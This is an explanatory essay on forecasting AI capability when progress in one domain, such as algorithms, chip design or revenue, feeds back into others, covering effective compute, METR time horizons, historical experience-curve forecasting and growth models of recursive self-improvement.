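# Forecasting AI capability when progress in one domain accelerates others

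## How progress in one AI domain feeds another

Most forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do start from past rates of improvement in test scores, computing power and training methods. These rates may not hold, because AI systems now help build their successors. They write code for training runs, help design chips and earn money that pays for more chips. A gain in one area can therefore change the speed of progress in another, and eventually in the area where it began. Researchers disagree about how much this will speed up AI progress, and for how long.

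Some forecasts predict a level of performance. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the present trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could complete tasks that take a person weeks. Other forecasts give the probability of reaching a milestone by a certain date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Such dates depend heavily on how the forecaster defines the milestone. The economist Tom Cunningham collected the terms in use in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). William Nordhaus uses "Singularity" for economic growth above 20 per cent a year, while Tom Davidson uses "explosive growth" for world economic growth above 30 per cent a year. Two forecasters who expect the same growth rates could therefore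 give different dates.

A domain here is a field of research or deployment whose progress observers can track separately, such as training algorithms, chip design, software engineering or mathematics. The boundaries are partly a matter of convenience, since one model may work in all of these fields. If a larger training run produces a model that is better at both coding and mathematics, the two improvements share a cause, but this is not feedback because neither sped up the other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a feedback loop as a process in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. They add that most technologies probably have such loops, and that AI has had them for a long time.

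### How forecasters measure progress

Training a large model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, called compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as a reference point. They report that the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

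Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute, as if it had kept its old methods and quadrupled its training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, rounded down from 11.25. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is uncertain, and the report also cites an estimate of sixfold, which would raise the product to 22.5. Because the factors multiply, faster progress in chips, finance or algorithms raises the total even if the other two continue as before.

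Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. To measure its capabilities, many forecasters use the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Evaluators time human experts on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a time horizon of twelve hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert twelve hours, however long the model itself takes. Anthropic's essay gives horizons for software tasks of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least sixteen hours, which is near the limit of what its task set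 can measure.

Models reach the maximum score even sooner on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum fifteen months later, after which the scores could no longer show which of two good models was better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Old and new models have often taken different tests, so the method uses the tests they share to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale. This makes it possible to plot a long trend line. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, whereas a time horizon at least refers to a recognisable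 piece of work.

### The main loops

The most direct feedback loop is in AI research itself. A better model does more of the research, the research raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency yields a better model from the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Anthropic tests the first step on a small scale with every new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to study, a skill in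 which Anthropic still sees a large gap between its models and its staff. A 52-fold gain is also unlikely on production code that engineers have already spent years tuning.

AI also improves the software and chips that AI runs on. Google DeepMind (2025) described how AlphaEvolve, its AI system for discovering algorithms, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in neural networks. This sped up one routine in the company's Gemini models by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in the TPU, the chip that Google designs for AI work. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve in chip design and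 that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits had gone into the next generation of TPUs.

These two improvements feed back into AI development at very different speeds. A faster routine can help the next training run, but a new circuit can't help until the chip is manufactured and installed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research group Forethought, calls the time for one pass through a feedback loop its generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. In a two-year forecast, a small gain that repeats every month may matter more than a large one that arrives with the next generation of hardware.

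Revenue creates another feedback loop. If a coding model becomes able to finish a day's work unaided, it attracts customers who had no use for a tool that completed single lines. The developer spends the extra revenue on chips, which allow more experiments and a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues regard this effect as self-evidently under way at the level of single companies. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, though revenue explains only part of that growth. The article traces the investment to scaling laws, which describe how more training compute predictably improves models, and to developers who extrapolated them. Companies thus buy chips partly because they forecast a capability, before it has produced any revenue.

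In the remaining loop, AI systems improve the training data for their successors. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already do this by curating or creating data. This is easiest for tasks that can be checked automatically. In SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report and writes a fix, and the project's own tests determine whether the fix works. A developer can build thousands of similar tasks, let a model attempt each one many times, and train the next model on the attempts that passed, with no human grading. Proofs that a computer can verify work equally well, but advice on how to run a company does not, because no program can mark it right or wrong. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which serve well-specified and checkable work such as optimising algorithms, from the broad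 capabilities that the wider economy needs. The loop could improve narrow capabilities rapidly while broad ones lag behind.

The loops also constrain one another. If AI lets researchers design ten times as many experiments but the company's chips can run only twice as many, compute becomes a bottleneck. Because compute is hard to replace with other inputs, it limits output however much those inputs grow. The company can ease the shortage by spending revenue on more chips, though this happens more slowly than software improves.

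### Slowing, exponential and superexponential growth

A feedback loop can produce growth of different shapes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows this with a simple equation that is common in the literature. Let *A* be the level of capability or efficiency, and let its gain per year equal *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *k* is a constant. Whenever *r* is above zero, a higher *A* brings larger gains, so there is positive feedback. The size of *r* determines the shape of the growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

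| Growth | Value of *r* | When *A* doubles, the yearly gain grows | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Superexponential | 2 | 4-fold | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

In the top row, *A* rises by more each year, but its percentage growth rate falls. "Slowing" refers to that rate. Under exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant. Under superexponential growth, it rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to twenty-four months, at which point *A* becomes infinite in the equation. Mathematicians call this a singularity. It is a property of the equation, and the Forethought essay expresses doubt that anyone who works on the question expects a real system to reach one. Superexponential growth also doesn't always produce a singularity.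 If the yearly gain is *A* times its logarithm, *A* outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

A small difference in the strength of feedback can determine whether a nuclear chain reaction dies away or grows exponentially, even though the mechanism is the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. If one neutron leads on average to less than one more, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor the number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The comparison illustrates a threshold but isn't evidence about superexponential growth, since a reactor just above 1 grows exponentially. Fermi could calculate in advance where the threshold lay, but nobody can yet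 do that for AI research.

Yudkowsky gives an argument for each of three outcomes. Progress might fizzle, because many computing problems require exponentially more work for each step of improvement. It might continue at a roughly exponential pace, as the world economy has for decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest their gains. Or it might explode, because an AI system can use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms, whereas humans have never been able to use theirs to make their brains larger or faster. The second argument rests on a long record, but the researchers themselves stayed the same throughout that period, and according to the third argument, that will change.

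Growth can also change type. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before any singularity, producing an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve can look exponential or steeper, so a good fit to past data does not show how far the rise will go. Anthropic acknowledges that its own trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks a stall is unlikely and has not yet seen them slow.

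### Good's argument and the term "recursive self-improvement"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes Good as saying that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

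The date was wrong, but that does not count against the mechanism. The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be or how much harder the next improvement will be. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that even a machine that takes over all the research may produce no explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

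Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s and may have coined it. He was writing about what he called seed AI, a program designed to understand and modify itself. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a forum summary of his December 2008 post, gives his prediction that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or shoot upwards, with almost no chance of progress at a roughly human pace. So far AI development has done neither. AI does a growing part of the research, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback, though it appears to be strengthening, cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. However, Yudkowsky was describing a program that rewrites its own code, which is very different from a company that depends on staff, coding agents and chip orders.

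Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. METR (2026) found that some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential, and Anthropic's essay reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. The Forethought essay defines it most broadly, including cases in which humans do almost all of the work and the gains soon fizzle out. In May 2026 Axios explained the term as AI helping to speed up AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw signs of it. In June Anthropic used the term for full autonomy and wrote that "we are not there yet". Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity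 of AI companies.

The difference matters to forecasters because autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. The analyst Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without humans. At that point, AI research would be fully autonomous but might well be slower than research by people and machines together. Conversely, people could still choose every research direction while the work between their decisions ran many times faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid RSI as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI systems would keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities if human labour, training compute and every other outside input stopped growing.

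## What past rates of innovation can and cannot predict

Researchers have tested trend forecasts on dozens of technologies, from beer to transistors, and many of the forecasts did well. Most tests use the cost of a unit of output, because a kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade, while television sets and AI models change. Researchers usually test by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to some past year and checking it against what happened afterward.

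### Moore's law and the experience curve

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used six proposed laws to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The best known is Moore's law, which in its general form holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced. Its main rival is Wright's law, or the experience curve, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture.

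Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A formula that combined the date with cumulative production fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Sahal explained the near tie in 1979. Production of most technologies grows exponentially, so each doubling of cumulative production takes about the same number of years. A constant fall in price per doubling is then also a constant fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) has figures for solar panels that show how closely the two laws can agree. Over four decades, cumulative production doubled about every 26 months and the price fell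 by about 11 per cent a year. The experience curve for the same data has the price falling by 23 per cent per doubling, which also works out at 11 per cent a year.

If production speeds up so that each doubling takes 13 months, Moore's law still has the price falling by 11 per cent a year, to 30 per cent of its starting level after ten years. Under Wright's law, the price falls by 21 per cent a year and ends at 9 per cent. Four decades of steady growth give a forecaster almost no help in choosing between these answers. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their database has too few cases of production departing from exponential growth to settle which law is right. More data of the same kind would add little. Lafond and colleagues show that a researcher can estimate the effect of experience precisely only if its growth rate has varied a lot, and that measuring experience as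 cumulative production smooths out most of the variation in production growth.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used better data, from American military production in the Second World War, when orders followed battlefield needs rather than prices. Output of one Ford armoured car rose to 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car continued to fall. They concluded that growing experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, based on 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data for more than 500 products and indices of contract prices. The effect of experience differed widely between products, so the even split is an average and a poor guide to any one of them. Still, it implies that a jump in production usually speeds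 up the fall in costs, which a forecast based only on the date would miss.

### How wide the error bands should be

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a cost that falls unusually far in one year has no tendency to return to the old trend line. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of yearly changes in the data and *τ* the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of the forecast is

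*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The term *τ* comes from future shocks. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the drift, and it grows faster. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data reach back. For a twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes, they are 20 and 80, so most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift well enough. (When the forecaster must also estimate *K* from so few points, the bands widen further.)

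Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and extending up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, apparently because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. They put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent, whereas the same figures without the correction give a little over 1 per cent.

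These results make a good case for trend extrapolation, with some limits. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The error bands therefore describe only technologies that improved, and a forecaster can't be sure that a new technology will be one of them. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, although few data series were long enough to test this.

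### Steady progress from growing effort

The research effort needed to sustain a constant rate of improvement can change greatly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher yields. Its best-known example is the density of computer chips. Keeping density doubling at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in this field has fallen by roughly 6 or 7 per cent a year. The paper reports the same pattern in other industries, products and firms. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund found it outside the United States.

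A forecaster in 1975 who extended the trend in chip density would have been right for decades, but only because companies and governments kept adding researchers fast enough to offset each researcher's declining productivity. Bloom and colleagues regard this as the general source of exponential growth. The trend line shows only the net effect of these two larger changes. Chip density would have grown more slowly if hiring had stopped, and it will grow more quickly if AI systems now add research effort faster than research gets harder.

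Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same number of transistors to a chip every year, that number is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so research productivity falls by definition. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it matters less for forecasting, because forecasters extrapolate percentage rates, and keeping a percentage rate constant required many more people.

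### How progress spreads between fields

None of these studies covers where a field's ideas come from. Patents offer some evidence, because each one cites the earlier patents it builds on. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million American patents to map which fields drew on which between 1975 and 1994. They then predicted each field's patenting in 1995–2004 from earlier patenting in the other fields it cited. Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, for example, had produced patents at similar rates in 1975–1984. Over the next decade, the main outside source of ideas for coatings grew much faster than the main source for nuclear and X-ray technology, and after 1995 patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

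Across all fields, these predictions explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting, though much of this may reflect size, since large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field over time, the share fell to 14 per cent, which is the more relevant figure for forecasting whether a field will speed up. A common boom in demand could also make connected fields grow together, so they compared how well a field's growth was predicted by patenting in the fields it drew on and in the fields that drew on it. Patenting in the fields it drew on was the main predictor, as one would expect if ideas flow from them. The results depended on keeping at least some computing and communications fields in the data, so spillovers from computing may account for much of the effect. This makes the study more relevant to AI but weaker evidence for a general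 law of innovation.

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) predicted growth in patenting for about 650 fields, which is harder than predicting its level because growth is far more erratic. They fitted a model that used the network of citations to data from 1947 to 2002, then forecast every year from 2003 to 2017. Its average error was 20 percentage points lower than that of standard models that used only each field's own past. The error was 28 points lower when they also supplied the actual future growth of neighbouring fields. A real forecaster would not have that information, so the 20-point gain is the fairer measure of practical value. The network model still did worse on average than the standard models for more than a third of the fields.

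Pichler and colleagues model a field's growth rate as the sum of two parts. The first comes from growth in the field's own research effort, and the second is *β* times the average growth of the fields it cites, including itself, weighted by their share of its citations. They estimated *β* at 0.85 for growth measured over one year and 0.94 over ten years. If *β* were above 1, growth would feed on itself and explode. The estimates may overstate how much fields influence one another, because they compare fields over the same period. A patent office change that raised every field's count would therefore also raise *β*. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of technical progress.

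Pichler and colleagues found that the network effects had become stronger over the previous 70 years. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, found a related pattern among patent classes linked in self-reinforcing loops, where each class draws on others in the set. At the start of their data, the average class in such a set produced twice as many patents a year as the average class outside it, and by 2011 it produced ten times as many. Busy fields attract more citations, which makes them more likely to end up in a loop, so the loops may not have caused the whole gap.

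### Why an old rate misleads when feedback strengthens

The model of Pichler and colleagues can show how a change in *β* affects a historical growth rate. Suppose for simplicity that all fields are alike and that rising research effort alone would make each grow by *e* per cent a year. Each field also gains from the others, so the steady growth rate is *e*/(1 − *β*). The table compares two cases with the same historical rate and shows the effect of raising *β* by 0.05 in both.

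| | Growth from own effort (*e*) | Old *β* | Old growth rate | New *β* | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 1.5% | 0.85 | 10% | 0.90 | 15% |
| Weak feedback | 5% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.55 | 11% |

A forecaster who knows only that growth has been 10 per cent a year can't tell these cases apart, even though the same change adds five percentage points in one and about one in the other. The past growth rate reflects feedback only at its past strength. Comparing many fields, as Pichler and colleagues did, can help estimate the past *β*, but data from before a change can't show how large the change will be. If AI systems have begun to do research that only people did before, forecasters need the *β* for the period since then, which has only just begun.

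Forecasters would need years of new data to detect the change. For a random walk, the uncertainty in the estimated drift is the volatility, *K*, divided by the square root of the number of years. Solar prices have a volatility of about 15 per cent a year, so it would take nine years of new data to reduce this uncertainty to five percentage points, the size of the change in the strong-feedback case. Monthly instead of yearly measurements would not help, because the estimate depends only on the first and last points. Forecasters would notice a change sooner if the series were less noisy or the drift changed by more.

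Feedback between fields also makes forecast errors grow faster with the horizon than Farmer and Lafond's formula implies. The formula assumes a random walk, in which a lucky year permanently raises the level of a technology but leaves its later growth unchanged. With feedback, a lucky year in one field can raise growth in the others and, through them, in the field where it began.

Forecast errors in different domains also become correlated, which matters for any forecast that multiplies several quantities, as forecasts of effective compute do. Suppose a forecaster projects the computing power of chips and the efficiency of algorithms separately, each with a typical error of 10 per cent, measured in logarithms. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, and therefore their errors. If the errors are independent, they will often offset each other, and the typical combined error is √(10²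 + 10²), or about 14 per cent. If they are fully correlated, they never offset each other, and the combined error is 20 per cent. Adding a third quantity with the same typical error, such as spending on chips, raises these figures to about 17 and 30 per cent.

Feedback pushes the true figure towards the higher end. If coding models improve more than expected, algorithm research and chip design may both advance faster than forecast. Forecasters can learn little about this from past errors if the two domains were only weakly linked at the time. Correlation has the opposite effect on a comparison between two technologies. Farmer and Lafond assumed independent errors when they calculated the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a rival technology. If a common cause moves both prices in the same direction, part of the error cancels out, so their assumption would make such a comparison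 look less certain than it is.

### The reply from steady growth

One could object that earlier technologies had feedback too. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and cheaper solar panels have attracted more buyers, whose orders helped make panels cheaper still. Yet most of the costs in these databases fell at fairly constant rates. Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Their forecasts also improved with more years of past data, up to the sixteen years they tested in detail, as one would expect if the underlying rates seldom change.

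Feedback alone is no reason to expect acceleration. Anyone who predicts it needs evidence that the feedback has become strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. But the steadiness of past progress is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because most of the cost series cover only a few decades, and information technology, the case closest to AI, looks less steady over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues cite studies in which computers improved superexponentially over long spans, as do Farmer and Lafond, who suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

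Bloom and colleagues found that increasing research effort kept growth steady. For most of the period they studied, the extra effort came from people, whom companies and universities must train and pay, so it could grow only so fast. If AI systems supply much of it, the effort can grow as fast as the systems improve and the stock of chips expands. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how strongly research output responds to extra effort and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. We cannot determine either from past growth rates alone.

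## Growth models in which research fields feed one another

Economists model how research responds to effort and how it gets harder. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. A forecaster can use these elasticities to work out whether progress would keep speeding up if nothing outside the system grew.

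### A single field

Most of this work builds on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let *A* be the stock of ideas in a field (for training algorithms, this can be algorithmic efficiency) and let *R* be research effort. Apart from a constant, the stock grows each year by

*R*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort, and φ is their elasticity with respect to the existing stock of ideas. The value of φ is positive if earlier ideas make later ones easier to find, and can be negative if researchers have already found the easy ones.

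If effort stays fixed, this is the equation from the first section with φ in place of *r*. Growth therefore accelerates by itself only if φ is above 1, which means that a 1 per cent larger stock brings more than 1 per cent more new ideas.

In most industries φ seems to be far lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a value of −2 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, based on Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the flow of new ideas to a quarter and the growth rate to an eighth. If λ is 1, restoring the old growth rate takes eight times the effort.

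Growth can be fast even when φ is below 1, as long as effort keeps growing, so a fast rate of progress doesn't show whether φ is above 1. If effort grows by *n* per cent a year, the stock eventually grows by λ*n*/(1 − φ) per cent a year. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, if a field keeps expanding its effort by 20 per cent a year, its stock eventually grows by 40 per cent a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but a steady rate requires inputs that keep growing for reasons outside the model.

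### The loop through AI capability

In Jones's model, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop between algorithms and AI capability. In their model, a better algorithm both adds to the stock of ideas that researchers build on and makes the AI systems that assist them more capable.

The strength of the second route is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability brings 0.35 per cent more new algorithmic ideas. The route then has a strength of 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. If φ is 0.4, the total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and progress accelerates without growth in staff or compute. Without the AI systems' help, the total elasticity would be 0.4, and progress would slow.

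A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so it is zero if any step fails. For example, an AI system may have excellent ideas for new algorithms, but they won't improve the next model if nobody can test them and build them into it.

Multiplying the elasticities also avoids a measurement problem. Capability has no natural unit, so a forecaster could just as reasonably use the square of a capability score as the score itself. Squaring the score doubles the elasticity of capability to algorithms and halves the elasticity of new algorithms to capability, so the product stays at 0.7.

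### Two fields that help each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a network of fields, in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, research on algorithms could make research on chip design more productive, and vice versa. The elasticities now form a matrix.

| | Effect of 1% more stock in algorithms | Effect of 1% more stock in chip design |
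|---|---|---|
| New ideas in algorithms | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| New ideas in chip design | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If only one field advances, its growth slows because its own elasticity, 0.6, is below 1. If both stocks rise by 1 per cent, each field gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent more new ideas, and growth accelerates in both. Here 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. More generally, some mix of percentage increases in the stocks raises every field's flow of new ideas by the same multiple of the increase in its own stock. That multiple is the largest eigenvalue, and growth accelerates by itself when it is above 1.

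If the two stocks start equal, the growth rate is proportional to the stock raised to the power 0.1. After the stock doubles ten times, the growth rate has doubled, since 2<sup>10 × 0.1</sup> = 2. Lowering the cross-elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the eigenvalue to 0.9, and the growth rate then halves after ten doublings of the stock. The table shows how much each stock grows if research effort stays fixed and the first doubling takes twelve months in every case.

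| Cross-elasticity | Largest eigenvalue | Doublings after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| 0 (no help) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

After two years, the stocks have grown 4.2-fold in the first row and 3.8-fold in the second, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in real data. After ten years, they have grown about 65,000-fold and 220-fold, respectively. In the equations, the stocks in the first row become infinite after about fifteen years.

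The help has to run in both directions. When each field's own elasticity is below 1, the pair accelerates only if the product of the two cross-elasticities is greater than the product of the two fields' shortfalls from 1. The shortfalls here are 0.4 each, so the product of the cross-elasticities must exceed 0.16. Cross-elasticities of 0.5 each give 0.25, which is enough, but 0.3 each give only 0.09. If algorithms helped chip design with an elasticity of 1, but chip design helped algorithms with an elasticity of only 0.1, the product would be 0.1 and growth would slow, even though these cross-elasticities sum to 1.1 and the pair of 0.5s sums to only 1.0.

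A forecaster who watches only one field can also misjudge how the two are growing together. With cross-elasticities of 0.5, a field growing more than 1.25 times as fast as its partner slows down at first, because its own diminishing returns outweigh the help it receives until the partner catches up. Algorithmic progress could therefore slow while chip design sped up, even if the system's overall growth would later accelerate.

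The model also accounts for the previous section's formula, *e*/(1 − β), in which *e* is the growth that rising effort alone would produce. When all fields are alike, β is the largest eigenvalue. At a cross-elasticity of 0.3, β is 0.9 and growth settles at ten times *e*. At 0.5, growth never settles at a steady rate. Pichler and colleagues' estimates of β from patents, 0.85 to 0.94, are just below the threshold of 1, though they may be too high for the reasons given in the previous section.

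### Chips, robots and revenue

In the Forethought research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens once AI systems do all the work of improving AI. They distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The first two need only research and design, but the third also needs physical labour, so robots have to be able to build the factories.

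For each loop, they define *r* as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This is λ/(1 − φ) in Jones's notation, so it differs from the exponent *r* in the first section's equation, but the threshold is the same. If better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the yearly gain is proportional to *A*<sup>λ + φ</sup>. That exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/(1 − φ) is above 1.

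Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and so does doubling its number of chips. Because both gains enter research in the same way, their *r* values add. Two loops with an *r* of 0.6 would each slow down alone but would accelerate together, with a total of 1.2. This is a special case of the eigenvalue test. For chip production, *r* should be about 1 even without better technology, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips. Better robot designs would raise it, and scarce raw materials could lower it.

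Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the software loop has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip-technology loop 65 per cent and the chip-production loop 80 per cent. They put the chance at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. If the loops' prospects were independent, the chance that at least one would suffice alone would be over 96 per cent, which is higher than their estimate for all three combined. But some doubts apply to every loop. For example, all three are weaker if extra intelligence helps little with research. Such shared doubts make both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than they would be if the loops were independent.

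Companies can also buy more chips as their revenue grows, long before robots build chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this revenue loop, the extra chips raise capability directly if the company trains larger models on them, and improve the algorithms if it uses them to run experiments and AI researchers.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these routes combine. Suppose φ is 0.4, a shortfall of 0.6 from 1, and capability rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability brings 0.3 per cent more new algorithmic ideas and 0.3 per cent more revenue, and that 1 per cent more research compute brings 0.5 per cent more ideas.

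- The loop from algorithms to capability and back contributes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.
- Revenue spent on training compute contributes 0.3.
- Revenue spent on research compute contributes 0.3 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.25.

The total is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1, although the algorithm loop alone reaches only half of it. The example assumes that 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new chips a year. This assumption suits a single company better than a whole industry, because companies bid up chip prices when they all expand together. Cunningham and colleagues also note that outside investors fund much of AI companies' spending. For now, this loop therefore depends partly on investors' expectations and could weaken if they lost confidence, even while capabilities were still rising.

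### Why a loop can lose strength

So far the elasticities have been constant. Cunningham and colleagues think they will likely change, and if they do, a system that passes the test today can fail it later.

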